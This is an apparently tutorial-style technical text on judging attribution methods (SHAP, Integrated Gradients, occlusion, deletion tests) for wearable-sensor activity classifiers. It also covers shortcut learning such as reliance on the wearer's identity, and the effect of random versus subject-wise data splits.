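Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff between players who earned it together. For a classifier, the players are the units of the window. Imagine starting with every unit replaced and restoring them one at a time in random order. A unit's Shapley value is the average change in the score when the program restores it, over all possible orders. As a formula, with v(S) for the score when only the units in S are present,

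φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ], over all sets S without i

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the units in S come before unit i. The second bracket is the effect of restoring unit i when the units in S are already present. Like Integrated Gradients, Shapley values satisfy completeness, here with the fully replaced window as the baseline.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods for calculating or estimating these values. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to find them exactly without trying every combination. For other classifiers, KernelSHAP fits a linear model to altered copies, as LIME does, but a copy with k of the n units present receives the weight

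(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from n. With four channels, copies with one or three channels have a weight of 0.25 and copies with two have a weight of 0.125. The fit must match the scores exactly when all units are present and when none are. If the program includes every combination, the result equals the Shapley values.

Another option is to sample random orders. Each order takes about one run per segment, so 100 orders of 32 segments need about 3,200 runs instead of 4.3 billion. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. Using a variant of Shapley values, Menadjiev and colleagues found that the ranking from 128 orders had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from their longest calculation. The individual values were less precise, with an error of about 14% of the average value.

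Even estimates can be slow to compute. On a desktop processor, Das and colleagues needed 5.9 seconds per explanation for LIME, 695 seconds (almost 12 minutes) for SHAP, and 739 seconds for Anchors, which searches for an if-then rule that preserves the label. Grouping the 990 inputs by sensor would have left 33 units, but the explanations would no longer have shown which times mattered.

### Two channels with the same information

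Suppose two channels both have the value 1, the replacement value is 0, and the score is the larger of the two channel values. Occluding either channel alone leaves the score at 1 because the other channel is still 1. Occluding both lowers the score to 0. Shapley values average each channel's contribution over the two orders in which the channels can be added. In each order, the first channel raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each channel gets 0.5.

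The table compares this score with three others for the same inputs:

| Score | Effect of occluding channel 1 | Effect of occluding channel 2 | Effect of occluding both | Shapley values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger of the two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Product of the two | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Channel 1 only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |

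Occluding one channel at a time shows what happens when one sensor fails, and for that question the two zeros for the larger-value score are correct. Occluding both channels together shows whether the network needs the information they share. Shapley values are suited to dividing the credit for a score, but they don't show whether the channels can replace each other. Each channel gets 0.5 when the score is the larger value, where one channel is enough, and also when it is the product, where losing either channel reduces the score to zero.

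LIME's result depends on how it weights the copies. If all four combinations count equally and there is no penalty, each channel gets 0.5 for the larger-value score. If the original has a weight of 1, the copies missing one channel have 0.5, and the copy missing both has 0.1, each channel gets 0.2. As the weight of the copy missing both channels approaches zero, LIME's result approaches the zeros from single occlusion.

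Shapley values also depend on whether the replacement for a missing channel takes the remaining channels into account. In the invented walking window, the magnitude channel equals the vertical one. Suppose a network uses only the vertical channel. If the program replaces channels independently, the magnitude gets no credit. If it instead fills in a missing channel with the values that the others imply, it can reconstruct the vertical channel from the magnitude, and the magnitude gets half the credit even though the network ignores it.

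Sarpong and Commey describe a continuing disagreement about whether the values that replace a removed channel should depend on the other channels. Independent replacement shows what the model uses but can test it on impossible inputs. Replacement based on the other channels keeps the inputs realistic but attributes importance to information that the model doesn't use. Independent replacement, with correlated channels grouped into one unit, is generally better for explaining a particular network.

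### Choosing which sensors to keep

Designers want to use attributions to decide which sensors to remove, since fewer sensors make a device cheaper and easier to wear. Kundu and colleagues report that Benos and colleagues applied TreeSHAP to a classifier of the movements people make while working with robots on farms. Magnetometers on the torso were especially important, and the researchers used the results to guide sensor placement. A magnetometer measures the magnetic field, so its readings partly depend on which way the wearer faces. A high attribution score could therefore come from the layout of the work site as well as from the movement.

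Ranking channels by Shapley value can mislead when some of them are redundant. Suppose two identical channels contribute 1 to the score, whether one or both are present, and a third contributes another 0.6. The identical channels get Shapley values of 0.5 each, so the third ranks first. A designer who could keep only one channel and followed this ranking would lose 1 point, whereas keeping one of the identical channels would lose only 0.6.

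*Multi-Method Explainability for Multi-Sensor Wearable HAR* (2026) compared occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values on the same network. The network recognised 12 activities from eight groups of channels at the chest, wrist and ankle, with 98.2% accuracy on two people it had not trained on. In the occlusion test, setting the ankle magnetometer to zero reduced accuracy to 51.1%, by far the largest fall. Removing the wrist accelerometer caused the next largest, to 82.4%. However, Shapley values ranked magnetometers near the bottom, and Integrated Gradients ranked the ankle magnetometer sixth of eight.

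The researchers conclude that the methods largely agree, which is true of the accelerometers but not of the magnetometer, the sensor with the largest effect. They suggest that the magnetometer works as a gating signal that contributes little on average, even though the network fails without it. This is possible because a Shapley value for eight groups gives a weight of only one eighth to the effect of removing a group while all the others are present. If the magnetometer mattered only in that situation, its Shapley value would be one eighth of its occlusion effect.

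Replacing channels with zeros may also have exaggerated the fall. Because the channels were standardised, zero meant a constant reading at the training average, which a runner's ankle is unlikely to produce. The samples also differed, since occlusion covered the whole test set but the Shapley values came from 32 windows, with 20 random orders each. Exact Shapley values would have needed 256 runs per window, not many more than the roughly 160 used for sampling.

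The researchers recommend wrist and ankle accelerometers as a minimal set, and keeping the magnetometers where failing to detect a run could be dangerous. They acknowledge that they did not retrain the network without the removed sensors. A retrained network might work without the magnetometer, as the one trained by Khaertdinov and Asteriadis did without the gyroscope. Attributions can help a designer choose which sets of sensors to try, but the final choice should depend on how accurate the retrained classifiers are on new people.

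### SHAP on handcrafted features and on raw samples

Papers often report SHAP results in the same way whether a classifier uses handcrafted features or raw samples. With handcrafted features, SHAP can show, for example, that a low dominant frequency raised the score for impaired gait. With raw samples, it can only identify a stretch of signal that affected the score, such as samples 40 to 60 of the vertical channel.

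Kundu and colleagues describe both kinds of analysis on the UCI smartphone data. One used SHAP to explain a tree-based classifier with named time and frequency features. The other used SHAP to explain a network, and "features 0–4" were the most important. Readers can't use these numbers without knowing whether feature 0 is a sample, a channel or a computed quantity.

*Explainable Machine Learning for Human Activity Recognition Using Auxetic cTPU Knee-Worn Sensors* (Elkhouly, Asghar and Raj, 2026) uses SHAP to explain two tree-based classifiers with 30 handcrafted features, and a separate analysis over time to explain a recurrent network that received the raw signal. In the SHAP results for the tree-based classifiers, the signal's power spectrum and main frequency were the most consistently influential features. The recurrent network may have used something else. All 75 movement cycles came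 from one person, so the ranking may not hold for other people.

An explanation based on named features can reflect how the label was calculated rather than anything about health. *From wrist data to lifespan* (Shim, Bishehsari and colleagues, 2026) used a week of wrist data from each of 62,364 adults to predict whether their estimated biological age was above their actual age. In the SHAP analysis, a weak daily rhythm of activity pushed the prediction towards faster ageing. But biological age was itself estimated with a formula based on the average level, amplitude and timing of that rhythm, and the amplitude and timing were also inputs to the classifier. The SHAP ranking therefore partly recovers the formula behind the label.

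SHAP can also test a feature-based classifier on combinations of feature values that no real window could produce. If it replaces the standard deviation with zero but keeps a dominant frequency of 2 Hz, the features describe a phone that is both motionless and moving at a walking rhythm. Replacing related features together avoids the worst of these contradictions.

A raw-signal network doesn't receive named features, so to explain its decisions in terms of them, researchers have to change a feature, turn the result back into a signal and run the network on it. Menadjiev and colleagues do this for ECGs with features such as the level, trend and peak of each region. They also rebuild the original signal from its features and calculate how much of the score is lost, since the features cannot explain that part of the decision. To do the same for gait, researchers would need a generator that can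 change one property of a step, such as its duration, and still produce a step that someone could take.

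## Testing whether an attribution reflects the model

An attribution method will produce scores for any window, even if those scores have little to do with how the network reached its decision. A map of the scores is plausible if it matches what people expect, and faithful if it reflects what the model computes. For example, a map that highlights footfalls in a walking window is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the network used the vibration of a treadmill motor instead. A faithful map would then highlight the vibration, even though that would look wrong to people. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *AnchorMoE* that a faithful explanation can be implausible even when a classifier's score is an exact sum of contributions from each segment, since the sum may correctly show that the classifier relies on background noise.

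Kundu and colleagues report that researchers still commonly judge explanations of activity classifiers by eye, which only tests whether they look plausible. Measuring how much an attribution map overlaps with an expert's markings has the same weakness, because the network may use something outside the marked area. To test whether an explanation is faithful to the network, a developer has to change the network or its input and observe the effect.

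### Randomising the weights

If a trained network's weights are replaced with random numbers, it can no longer recognise walking, so the saliency map that explains its output should change too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed this test. One version randomises the layers one at a time, from the output back to the input, until all of them are random, and compares the new map with the original after each step. A common measure is rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps put the input samples in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

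An attribution method passes if the correlation drops to about zero and fails if its map hardly changes. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Integrated Gradients passed on an image network as soon as the last layer was randomized. The best-known failure is guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back to the input.

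The result also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. The three-sample network from earlier shows why the input matters. For the signal (0, 2, 0), gradient × input always gives zero for the first and last samples, whatever the weights. If the absolute scores are then scaled to a peak of 1, the plots for a trained network and a random one will almost always be identical. Raw walking windows carry a similar risk because footfalls produce the largest readings, and any method that multiplies by the input will tend to highlight them. Comparing signed scores over many windows is safer.

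A related test trains a second network on shuffled labels and checks that its maps differ from the original network's. Sarpong and Commey call both tests necessary but not sufficient. Random numbers, drawn afresh for each map, would pass either test.

### Deleting the highest-scoring samples

The next test checks whether the samples with the highest scores affect the network's output most. A program replaces those samples and records how far the class probability falls. It then does the same with randomly chosen samples for comparison, because replacing any part of a window can change the output. The choice of replacement value matters as much here as it does for occlusion.

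In an invented example, a network gives a window of 512 samples a 0.90 probability of walking, and each sample has an attribution score. Replacing the 51 highest-scoring samples (the top 10%) lowers the probability to 0.55, while replacing 51 random samples lowers it to 0.80. Random replacement therefore accounts for 0.10 of the 0.35 fall, and the ranking accounts for the other 0.25.

A fair comparison needs many random deletions. Suppose the probability is 0.55 after the highest-scoring samples are deleted. If 100 random deletions give probabilities between 0.74 and 0.86, the attribution clearly passes. If they range from 0.50 to 0.95, its ranking may be no better than chance. The random deletions should also have a similar pattern to the deletion of high-scoring samples. High-scoring samples often cluster around steps, so deleting them removes whole steps, while scattered random deletions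 leave every step partly visible. Deleting randomly placed blocks of the same lengths makes the comparison fairer. In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) describe one test that deletes individual samples and another that deletes a connected stretch, and warn that each favours maps that match its own deletion pattern.

Some published methods do worse than random explanations. *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* (2024) compared eight explanations with random ones on 15 real datasets, some of them recordings of human motion. On one heartbeat dataset, three of the eight scored below the random explanation, which got 0.54 on a scale where the best explanation got 1. The paper recommends discarding any method that does worse than random on the data in question.

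Deleting exactly 10% is an arbitrary choice, so researchers often plot a deletion curve, which shows the probability as more and more samples disappear. The degradation score compares two such curves:

DS = (1/m) × Σ (Lᵢ − Hᵢ), for i = 1, …, m

Hᵢ is the probability after i steps of deleting samples from the highest score down, and Lᵢ is the probability after i steps of deleting from the lowest score up. Suppose that after steps 1, 2 and 3, H is 0.55, 0.35 and 0.25, and L is 0.88, 0.85 and 0.80. The differences, L − H, are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.55, so the degradation score, which is their mean, is 0.46. A score of 0 means the order made no difference on average, and a negative score means the supposedly unimportant samples mattered more.

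These curves test the order of the scores but not their size. Another measure, infidelity, is the average squared difference between the changes in output predicted from the scores and the actual changes. If the predicted falls are 0.5 and 0.2 and the actual falls are 0.4 and 0.3, the infidelity is 0.01.

### Keeping the altered windows familiar

As with occlusion, a large fall in probability may occur only because the altered signal is unrealistic. One remedy is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which deletes the top-ranked samples from both the training and test data, trains a new network, and measures how much less accurate it is than the original.

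ROAR takes a lot of computation, and it can reject a correct attribution. Suppose the original network uses only the vertical channel of the invented walking window, although the magnitude channel is identical. A faithful attribution would lead ROAR to delete the vertical channel, but the retrained network could use the magnitude channel instead and lose no accuracy. The result would make the vertical channel look unimportant to the original network.

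Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, also criticise retraining because the new network may use different features. They instead corrupted random parts of the signals while training the original network, so that the gaps in the deletion test would resemble its training data. They applied six attribution methods to three types of network, using synthetic signals, ECGs and the FordA benchmark. On one ECG, four methods gave very different maps for the same decision.

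Training a network on windows with gaps avoids one flaw of deletion tests, but only developers who can train the network themselves can do this. It may also teach the network to use more of the redundant evidence in a window. The results would then describe that network, and not necessarily one trained on complete windows.

*Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) recommends examining how the falls in score vary between windows as well as their average. An average fall of 0.35 could mean that every window's score fell by 0.35, or that half the scores fell by 0.70 and the rest did not change.

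### Why deletion works better for some classes

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found that windows often split this way by class. They tested five attribution methods on two types of convolutional network and four benchmark datasets, none of which contained human movement. For each class, they sampled 300 test signals and replaced up to half of each signal in steps of 2%, trying six replacement methods as well as constants from −2 to 2.

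To measure the imbalance, they subtracted a penalty from the average degradation score. With two classes, the penalty is half the difference between the class scores. If both classes have the same number of windows, the penalised score equals the lower of the two class scores, so the published averages also reveal the higher one. For occlusion scores on the InceptionTime network, with zeros as the replacement, the results were:

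| Dataset | Average score | Class with higher score | Class with lower score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FordA | 0.205 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| FordB | 0.103 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Wafer | 0.278 | 0.54 | 0.02 |

In all three datasets, one class accounted for nearly all of the average score. The replacements with the highest average scores often had the largest differences between classes. Baer and colleagues think the networks had learned to associate certain replacement values with one class. The experiments with constants partly support this, because changing the constant changed how evenly the test worked for the two classes.

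Movement data could easily have the same problem. Suppose a network recognises sitting by the absence of movement, and the deletion test replaces samples with a flat line. A sitting window is already nearly flat, so the predicted probability of sitting might fall only from 0.95 to 0.94, whichever samples the test deletes. Even a perfect attribution would get a degradation score close to zero. In a walking window, the same replacement removes steps, and a good attribution might score 0.50.

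The average score depends on how much sitting the dataset contains. If sitting windows score 0.01 and walking windows score 0.50, the average is 0.11 in a daily-life recording with 80% sitting and 20% walking, and 0.40 in a laboratory recording with 20% sitting and 80% walking. The network and the attributions could be equally good in both cases.

The penalty can hide this problem when there are many classes, because it averages the differences over all pairs of classes. Suppose five of six activities have a degradation score of 0.50 and the sixth, sitting, has a score of 0. The average is 0.42 and the penalty is only 0.08, so the penalised score is still 0.33, even though the test provides no information about sitting. Reporting the score for each activity is clearer.

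To test sitting windows properly, a developer needs a replacement that could change the label, such as segments of walking. Baer and colleagues similarly suggest using several replacements that push the prediction towards different classes. If the network distinguishes sitting from standing by the tilt of the phone, the replacement must also change the average level of each axis, because a flat line at the window's mean would preserve the tilt.

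### Small changes and retrained networks

The third test is whether the map stays similar when the input changes slightly. For sensor data, a developer can add as much noise as the sensor itself produces, or shift the window by a few samples and then shift the resulting map back to compare it with the original. Sarpong and Commey describe a strict version called max-sensitivity, which is the largest change in the map that any input change up to a chosen size can cause.

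Some instability in attributions comes from the network. The three-sample network responds to a fall between neighbouring samples. For the signal (1, 1.01, 1), the fall is between the second and third samples, and the gradient is (0, 1, −1). For (1, 0.99, 1), the fall is between the first and second, and the gradient is (1, −1, 0). The score is 0.01 for both signals. Both gradients are correct, but they are a poor summary of two nearly identical signals. Integrated Gradients with a constant baseline of 1 gives (0, 0.01, 0) for both.

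Pellano, Strümke and Ihlen (2024), in *From Movements to Metrics*, compared stability with faithfulness using a network that recognised human actions from the 3D positions of body joints, recorded with a depth camera. They explained its decisions with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients, and CAM, an older method that uses the network's output weights instead. For comparison, they gave the joints random scores. They moved the highest-scoring joints by 2.5 to 80 cm and measured how much the predicted probability changed, both for the action the network recognised best (jumping up) and for the one it recognised worst (writing).

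For the writing action, moving the joints with the highest random scores changed the prediction more than moving those ranked highest by CAM or Grad-CAM, except at a displacement of 80 cm. For jumping, the three rankings performed similarly at small displacements. But in the stability tests, CAM and Grad-CAM did better than random scores for both actions. Pellano and colleagues conclude that stability is the more dependable measure for this network, whose predictions changed very little even when joints were moved far.

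The test shifted each joint by the same amount in every frame, which may explain the poor faithfulness results. A constant shift leaves a joint's velocity unchanged, and velocity was one of the network's inputs, so the network could still use the original movement. The stability result is also weak evidence for the two methods, because newly drawn random scores are bound to be unstable. A map that always highlighted the hands would be perfectly stable but would not explain the network's decisions.

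Comparing maps between copies of the network trained from different random starts tests whether an attribution holds across training runs. If the maps differ while accuracy stays the same, each may still be faithful to its own copy, but none shows which channel is generally important for recognising the activity.

### Synthetic signals with known evidence

Nobody knows exactly which samples in a real recording a network should use, so researchers also build synthetic signals with an informative part in a known place.

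In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) created 70 such datasets from ten designs and seven kinds of background signal. Most signals had 50 channels and 50 time steps. In the standard design, they added a constant to a block of samples for one class and subtracted it for the other. They then measured precision (the share of highlighted samples that were informative) and recall (the share of informative samples that the map highlighted).

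The methods often found the right time steps but gave high scores to nearly every channel at those steps. In movement data, a map with this fault could correctly mark a footfall but wrongly score the gyroscope as highly as the accelerometer. Ismail and colleagues improved the maps by scoring time steps first, then scoring channels within the important steps, and multiplying the two scores. A follow-up, *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021), improved results on the benchmark by changing how the networks were trained, although transformers still had the worst maps.

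The benchmark also cast doubt on deletion tests. The attribution methods whose deletions caused the largest drops in accuracy usually had the lowest precision and recall, even though the replacement values came from the original background distribution.

Turbé and colleagues object that the benchmark assumes a network uses all the informative samples and nothing else. A network may need only five samples from a large block, and an attribution map that correctly marks only those five would have low recall. They also point out that a network can detect a constant shift from the average alone, without learning anything about timing. In their own synthetic dataset, the network has to combine at least two features and learn how they change over time.

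A second study, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025), compared deletion scores directly with the known locations of added patterns. Each signal had 150 samples of noise, with a level shift, pulse, sine wave or trend added at a random position. In half of the eight datasets, the pattern was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other half it was twice as long. The researchers trained two networks on each dataset and tested three attribution methods.

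One measure was how well the scores separated samples inside the pattern from those outside it, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. By this measure, the attributions were better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but by the degradation score, they were better for class 0 in six. For individual signals, the average rank correlation between the two measures was weak, ranging from −0.18 to 0.29 depending on the dataset and class.

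The location and degradation scores could disagree enough to reverse the order of the results. For occlusion on one network, when the classes differed in the strength of a sine wave, the location score was 0.31 for the weaker wave and 0.68 for the stronger one. With zeros as the replacement, the degradation score was 0.56 for the weaker wave and 0.23 for the stronger one.

These results don't show which measure was wrong. The known location is where the researchers put the difference between the classes, but the network may have used only part of that difference. Baer and colleagues suggest that this happened with level shifts, where the attributions probably focused on the edges. But the results show that even in very simple signals, a good deletion score is not evidence that a map has found the whole pattern that distinguishes an activity.

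A better synthetic test first checks that the network uses the planted pattern. Sarpong and Commey describe a version for text classifiers that could also work for movement data. A developer could add a faint 7 Hz vibration to every stair-climbing window in the training data, then add the same vibration to test windows of level walking. If the predicted label changes to stair climbing, the network has learned to use the vibration. The attribution for those windows should give high relevance to 7 Hz, or to the channel that contains it.

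### When methods disagree

Disagreement between attribution methods is normal. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They suggest four steps for investigating a disagreement, which for an activity classifier would be:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output, such as the walking score before softmax, and assign scores to the same units, such as individual samples or whole channels.
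2. Compare their baselines and how they treat missing channels.
3. Run each method with more integration steps or random samples to see whether the difference shrinks.
4. Treat the disagreement as real only if the methods still differ with these choices matched.

If the disagreement between attribution methods is real, the developer can test the disputed claim directly. For example, if one method ranks the gyroscope first and another ranks it last, the developer can replace all the gyroscope channels with recordings from other activities to see whether the network depends on them. Averaging the two attribution maps would not settle the question and could hide the disagreement.

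Agreement between methods can also be misleading. CAM and Grad-CAM ranked the joints identically in Pellano and colleagues' network, but the two calculations are so similar that this is hardly independent confirmation. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods work differently, as Integrated Gradients and occlusion do.

Different tests can also rank attribution methods differently. Löffler and colleagues compared nine methods using six measures, including weight randomisation, deletion and robustness to small changes. The measures were largely unrelated, and no method did best on all of them. A developer should therefore choose the tests before seeing the results and report the results of every test, since it would otherwise be easy to pick one that favours a preferred map.

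### What to report

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. All ten items apply to activity classifiers. A report on a walking classifier might fill them in as follows, with invented details and results:

| Item | What to report | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | Model and output | Convolutional network; walking score before softmax |
| R2 | Units and display | Each sample in four channels; signed scores, not rescaled |
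| R3 | Baseline | Window mean; repeated with a recording of standing still |
| R4 | Treatment of missing information | One fixed baseline per calculation |
| R5 | Path or sampling | Integrated Gradients along a straight line, 100 steps |
| R6 | Mathematical properties | Completeness holds |
| R7 | Approximation and randomness | Scores add up to within 1% of the change in output; five training seeds |
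| R8 | Randomisation test | Rank correlation 0.04 after randomising the output layer |
| R9 | Faithfulness and stability | Degradation score 0.46; rank correlation 0.85 after adding sensor noise |
| R10 | Known weaknesses | Magnitude channel repeats the vertical one |

Items R7 to R9 cover the tests in this section. R8 requires at least one randomisation test, and R9 requires at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. One of Sarpong and Commey's own examples, a credit-risk model, does not meet R9 because it includes infidelity but no measure of stability.

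The checklist is a proposal, not an established standard. For activity data, reports should also include the deletion results for each activity and the result of random deletion, both of which the checklist omits. In the example above, the degradation score of 0.46 might be an average of 0.90 for walking and 0.02 for sitting, but the table would not show this.

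## Checking for reliance on the wearer, the device or the recording protocol

An attribution can pass these tests and still describe a classifier that will fail on new patients. Suppose a clinic lends its patients a phone while healthy volunteers use their own. A network could separate the two groups by the bias of the clinic's sensor, and a faithful attribution would reflect that. Researchers call a pattern a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training data but is not the movement or symptom of interest. The most studied shortcut in health sensing is the wearer's identity.

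### How recognisable a person's gait is

*Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* (Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes several models trained to identify a person from a single stride. In one session, 57 healthy adults each walked barefoot along a 10-metre path 20 times. Force plates measured the forces between foot and floor, and infrared cameras tracked markers on the body, which gave the joint angles. Before training the models, the researchers divided the forces by body weight and rescaled each stride to 101 time points.

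Guessing would identify the right person 1.8% of the time. Using the forces alone, two convolutional networks identified the person correctly from 99.1% and 99.2% of unseen strides, and a linear support vector machine did so from all of them. With joint angles in all three planes, every model in the main comparison reached at least 99.9%, so deep learning was hardly needed to tell these people apart.

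Horst and colleagues then used LRP to find which parts of the input the models used to identify each person. Most of the input had almost no relevance, and the relevant parts differed between people. For one person it was the sideways force about 10% of the way through the stride, and for another the vertical force at about 90%. The relevant joint angles were usually from the stance phase, when the foot is on the ground, although one person was identified by how the ankle bent while the foot was in the air. For the same person, LRP mostly highlighted the same features across different models.

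Because each person came only once, the models might have relied on something specific to that day, such as where the assessors had placed the markers. *Individuality decoded by running patterns* (Hoitz, von Tscharner and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 50 novice runners who came to the laboratory twice, eight weeks apart. A network trained on the first day's strides matched 96.1% of the second day's strides to the correct runner, even though all the runners had followed an exercise programme in between. The researchers normalised each runner's data with that runner's own average, which would be impossible for an unknown person, so the figure may not carry over to a real identification system. But it is good evidence that individual differences last longer than one session.

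A phone's accelerometer can pick up such differences. Aquino and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the wearer during each of 17 activities and falls, using three-second windows of data from 30 people. The average accuracy was 93.7%, and the F1 score was 100% for walking and 73% for lying down.

### What a random split rewards

The simplest way to test a classifier is to assign windows to the training and test sets at random. If consecutive windows overlap by half, each one shares samples with the windows before and after it. With 70% of windows in the training set, about 91% of test windows (1 − 0.3²) share samples with at least one training window. Even without overlap, most test windows come from people whose data is also in the training set.

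In activity recognition, identifying the wearer makes the task easier because the network can compare a window with that person's own walking. Identity alone does not reveal the label, since the same person walks, sits and climbs stairs. The problem is worse in diagnosis, where each person usually has only one label, so a network that identifies a patient can output the diagnosis it learned for that patient without detecting any symptom.

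A subject-wise split prevents this by putting all of a person's data in either the training set or the test set. The most thorough version is leave-one-subject-out validation, in which a model is trained on everyone except one person and tested on that person, and the process is repeated for each participant. Gholamiangonabadi and colleagues tested neural networks both ways and got 99.85% accuracy with random folds but 85.1% with leave-one-subject-out. Bragança, Colonna and colleagues (2022), in *How Validation Methodology Influences Human Activity Recognition Mobile Systems*, cite that result and found a similar gap with handcrafted features. On three datasets with 59 people in total, average accuracy was 98% with random folds and 85.37% with new people. The accuracy of Aquino and colleagues' activity network fell further, from 97.8% to 75.5%.

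The first of these gaps, between accuracies of 99.85% and 85.1%, is the difference between 15 and 1,490 errors per 10,000 windows.

Some of the gap comes from overlapping windows rather than the wearer's identity. According to Bragança and colleagues, a study by Dehghani and colleagues found that random folds raised performance by about 10%, or 16% when windows overlapped. Testing on people included in the training data is reasonable if the device will be calibrated on its owner, though the test windows should still come from a later recording.

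### Measuring how much a classifier recognises people

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, call this problem identity confounding and propose a way to measure it. They shuffle the diagnoses between people but give all of one person's recordings the same label, so a healthy volunteer might be labelled a patient in every recording. They then split the recordings at random into training and test sets, and train and test a classifier on the shuffled labels.

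The false labels have nothing to do with disease, so a classifier that had learned only symptoms would have an AUROC of about 0.5, the chance level. A classifier that recognises people can still score well, because each person's false label is the same in training and testing. Repeating the procedure many times gives the range of scores that identity alone can produce.

For voice recordings from 11 people with Parkinson's disease and 11 without it, this range was centred on 0.95. The score with the true diagnoses fell in the middle of the range, so the classifier had apparently learned to recognise the speakers and little about the disease. It used only 13 handcrafted features, which shows that using named features does not prevent this problem. In a finger-tapping test with the same number of people, the score with the true diagnoses was above most of the shuffled ones, so that classifier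 had learned something about the disease as well. The shuffled scores fell as the number of participants grew, since a larger group is harder to memorise.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues did not analyse walking, but the accuracy with which people can be identified from their gait suggests that walking data would be at least as vulnerable. The error was also common. In a 2017 review they cite, 28 of 62 diagnostic studies with repeated measurements had used random splits. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026), which also used voice data, reports an AUROC for Parkinson's disease of 0.892 when recordings were split at random and 0.693 when they were split by person.

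Some researchers have defended random splits, arguing that patients vary so much that a network needs examples from all of them. Chaibub Neto and colleagues did find signs that their subject-wise classifiers had too little variety in their training data. They recommend recruiting more people, which seems right, because a random split makes the shortage harder to detect without adding anyone to the dataset.

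### Whether the explanations change as well

Bragança and colleagues trained random forests on the 561 features of the UCI smartphone data, validating once with random folds and once with a separate holdout set, and used SHAP to compare the most important features in each case. The two lists had 17 features in common, a difference of 15%. For single predictions, such as one person's walking, up to half of the top ten features differed.

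They conclude that with random folds the classifier selects features that suit the particular people in its training data. The evidence for this is weak. Many of the 561 features are correlated, so two forests trained on different samples of the same people might also rank them differently. That comparison would be needed to tell how much of the change came from the validation method. An overlap of 17 features suggests that the study's two forests worked in much the same way. The choice of split mainly affects how accurately the test measures a classifier's performance. A network trained with a subject-wise split can still memorise the people in its training set, but this doesn't raise its test score.

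Aquino and colleagues looked for signs of the wearer's identity in Grad-CAM maps, including the longer sections that their identity networks relied on. For walking, the activity network tested with a random split also relied on longer sections than the one tested on new people, and the researchers interpret the extra length as personal information. The random-split network also tended to be better at recognising activities in which the wearer was easy to identify, with a correlation of 0.775 across nine everyday activities.

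Differences in the amount of data per activity are a simpler explanation for that correlation. The dataset has 1,738 walking windows but only 153 of people standing up from a chair, and more data would help both networks. The drop in accuracy on new people was largest for sitting down, lying down and getting up from lying, which were among the worst activities for identifying people. If identity explained the drop, it should have been largest for the activities that reveal identity best.

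### Shortcuts that a subject-wise split leaves in place

The recordings of the same three activities had a fault. In one window, the readings changed as if the phone had turned by more than 90 degrees in 0.02 seconds. Aquino and colleagues think a sensor or app problem may have caused such jumps, or that someone may have joined pieces of different recordings when preparing the dataset. Grad-CAM showed that one of their networks focused on the jumps whether they split the data at random or by person, since splitting by person cannot remove a shortcut that different people's recordings share.

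The clinic's phone from the start of this section is a shortcut of this kind. Every new patient would carry the same phone model, so the network would pass a subject-wise test but fail when a patient used a different phone. Bento and colleagues reported much lower scores on new datasets, which shows how large the effect of changing datasets can be, but their results do not separate the effect of the device from those of the people and the protocol.

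Hospital routine can also act as a shortcut. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, Alve (2026) analysed wrist recordings from 23 people with depression and 32 without it, and obtained an AUROC of 0.928 with a subject-wise split. Five of the patients were in hospital, where the ward's timetable may have shaped their activity, but the AUROC without them was 0.927, so they don't explain the result. Patients had also recorded fewer days than the others (17.1 against 22.7 on average). When Alve matched the groups by length of recording, the AUROC fell to 0.890, but that analysis did not include a significance test. Other differences between the groups could still affect the result.

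Data can't always be split cleanly by person. For *IMU-Bench*, Li, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) had to merge duplicate and mirrored participant records in a gesture dataset before they could separate people properly. In another dataset, only one person had performed most of the 60 activities, so they trained on the first 80% of each recording and tested on the rest. Their fine-tuned model scored 86.1 out of 100 on that dataset, but only 36.8 on a dataset with five activities and new people. The datasets differ in many ways, but the higher score on 60 activities would be surprising if the two tests were equally hard.

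### Pretrained networks and identity

Pretraining can also introduce the wearer's identity into a classifier. *WavesFM* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model pretrained on pulse and accelerometer recordings, with a design that prevents an "identity shortcut". Here "identity" refers to the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, and not to the wearer. During part of the training, the model has to fill in missing parts of a week from the parts it is given. Its encoder could pass its input on unchanged and leave all the work to the next component. To prevent this, one branch of the model rebuilds the missing parts from an average of the encoder's output, which forces the encoder to summarise the week.

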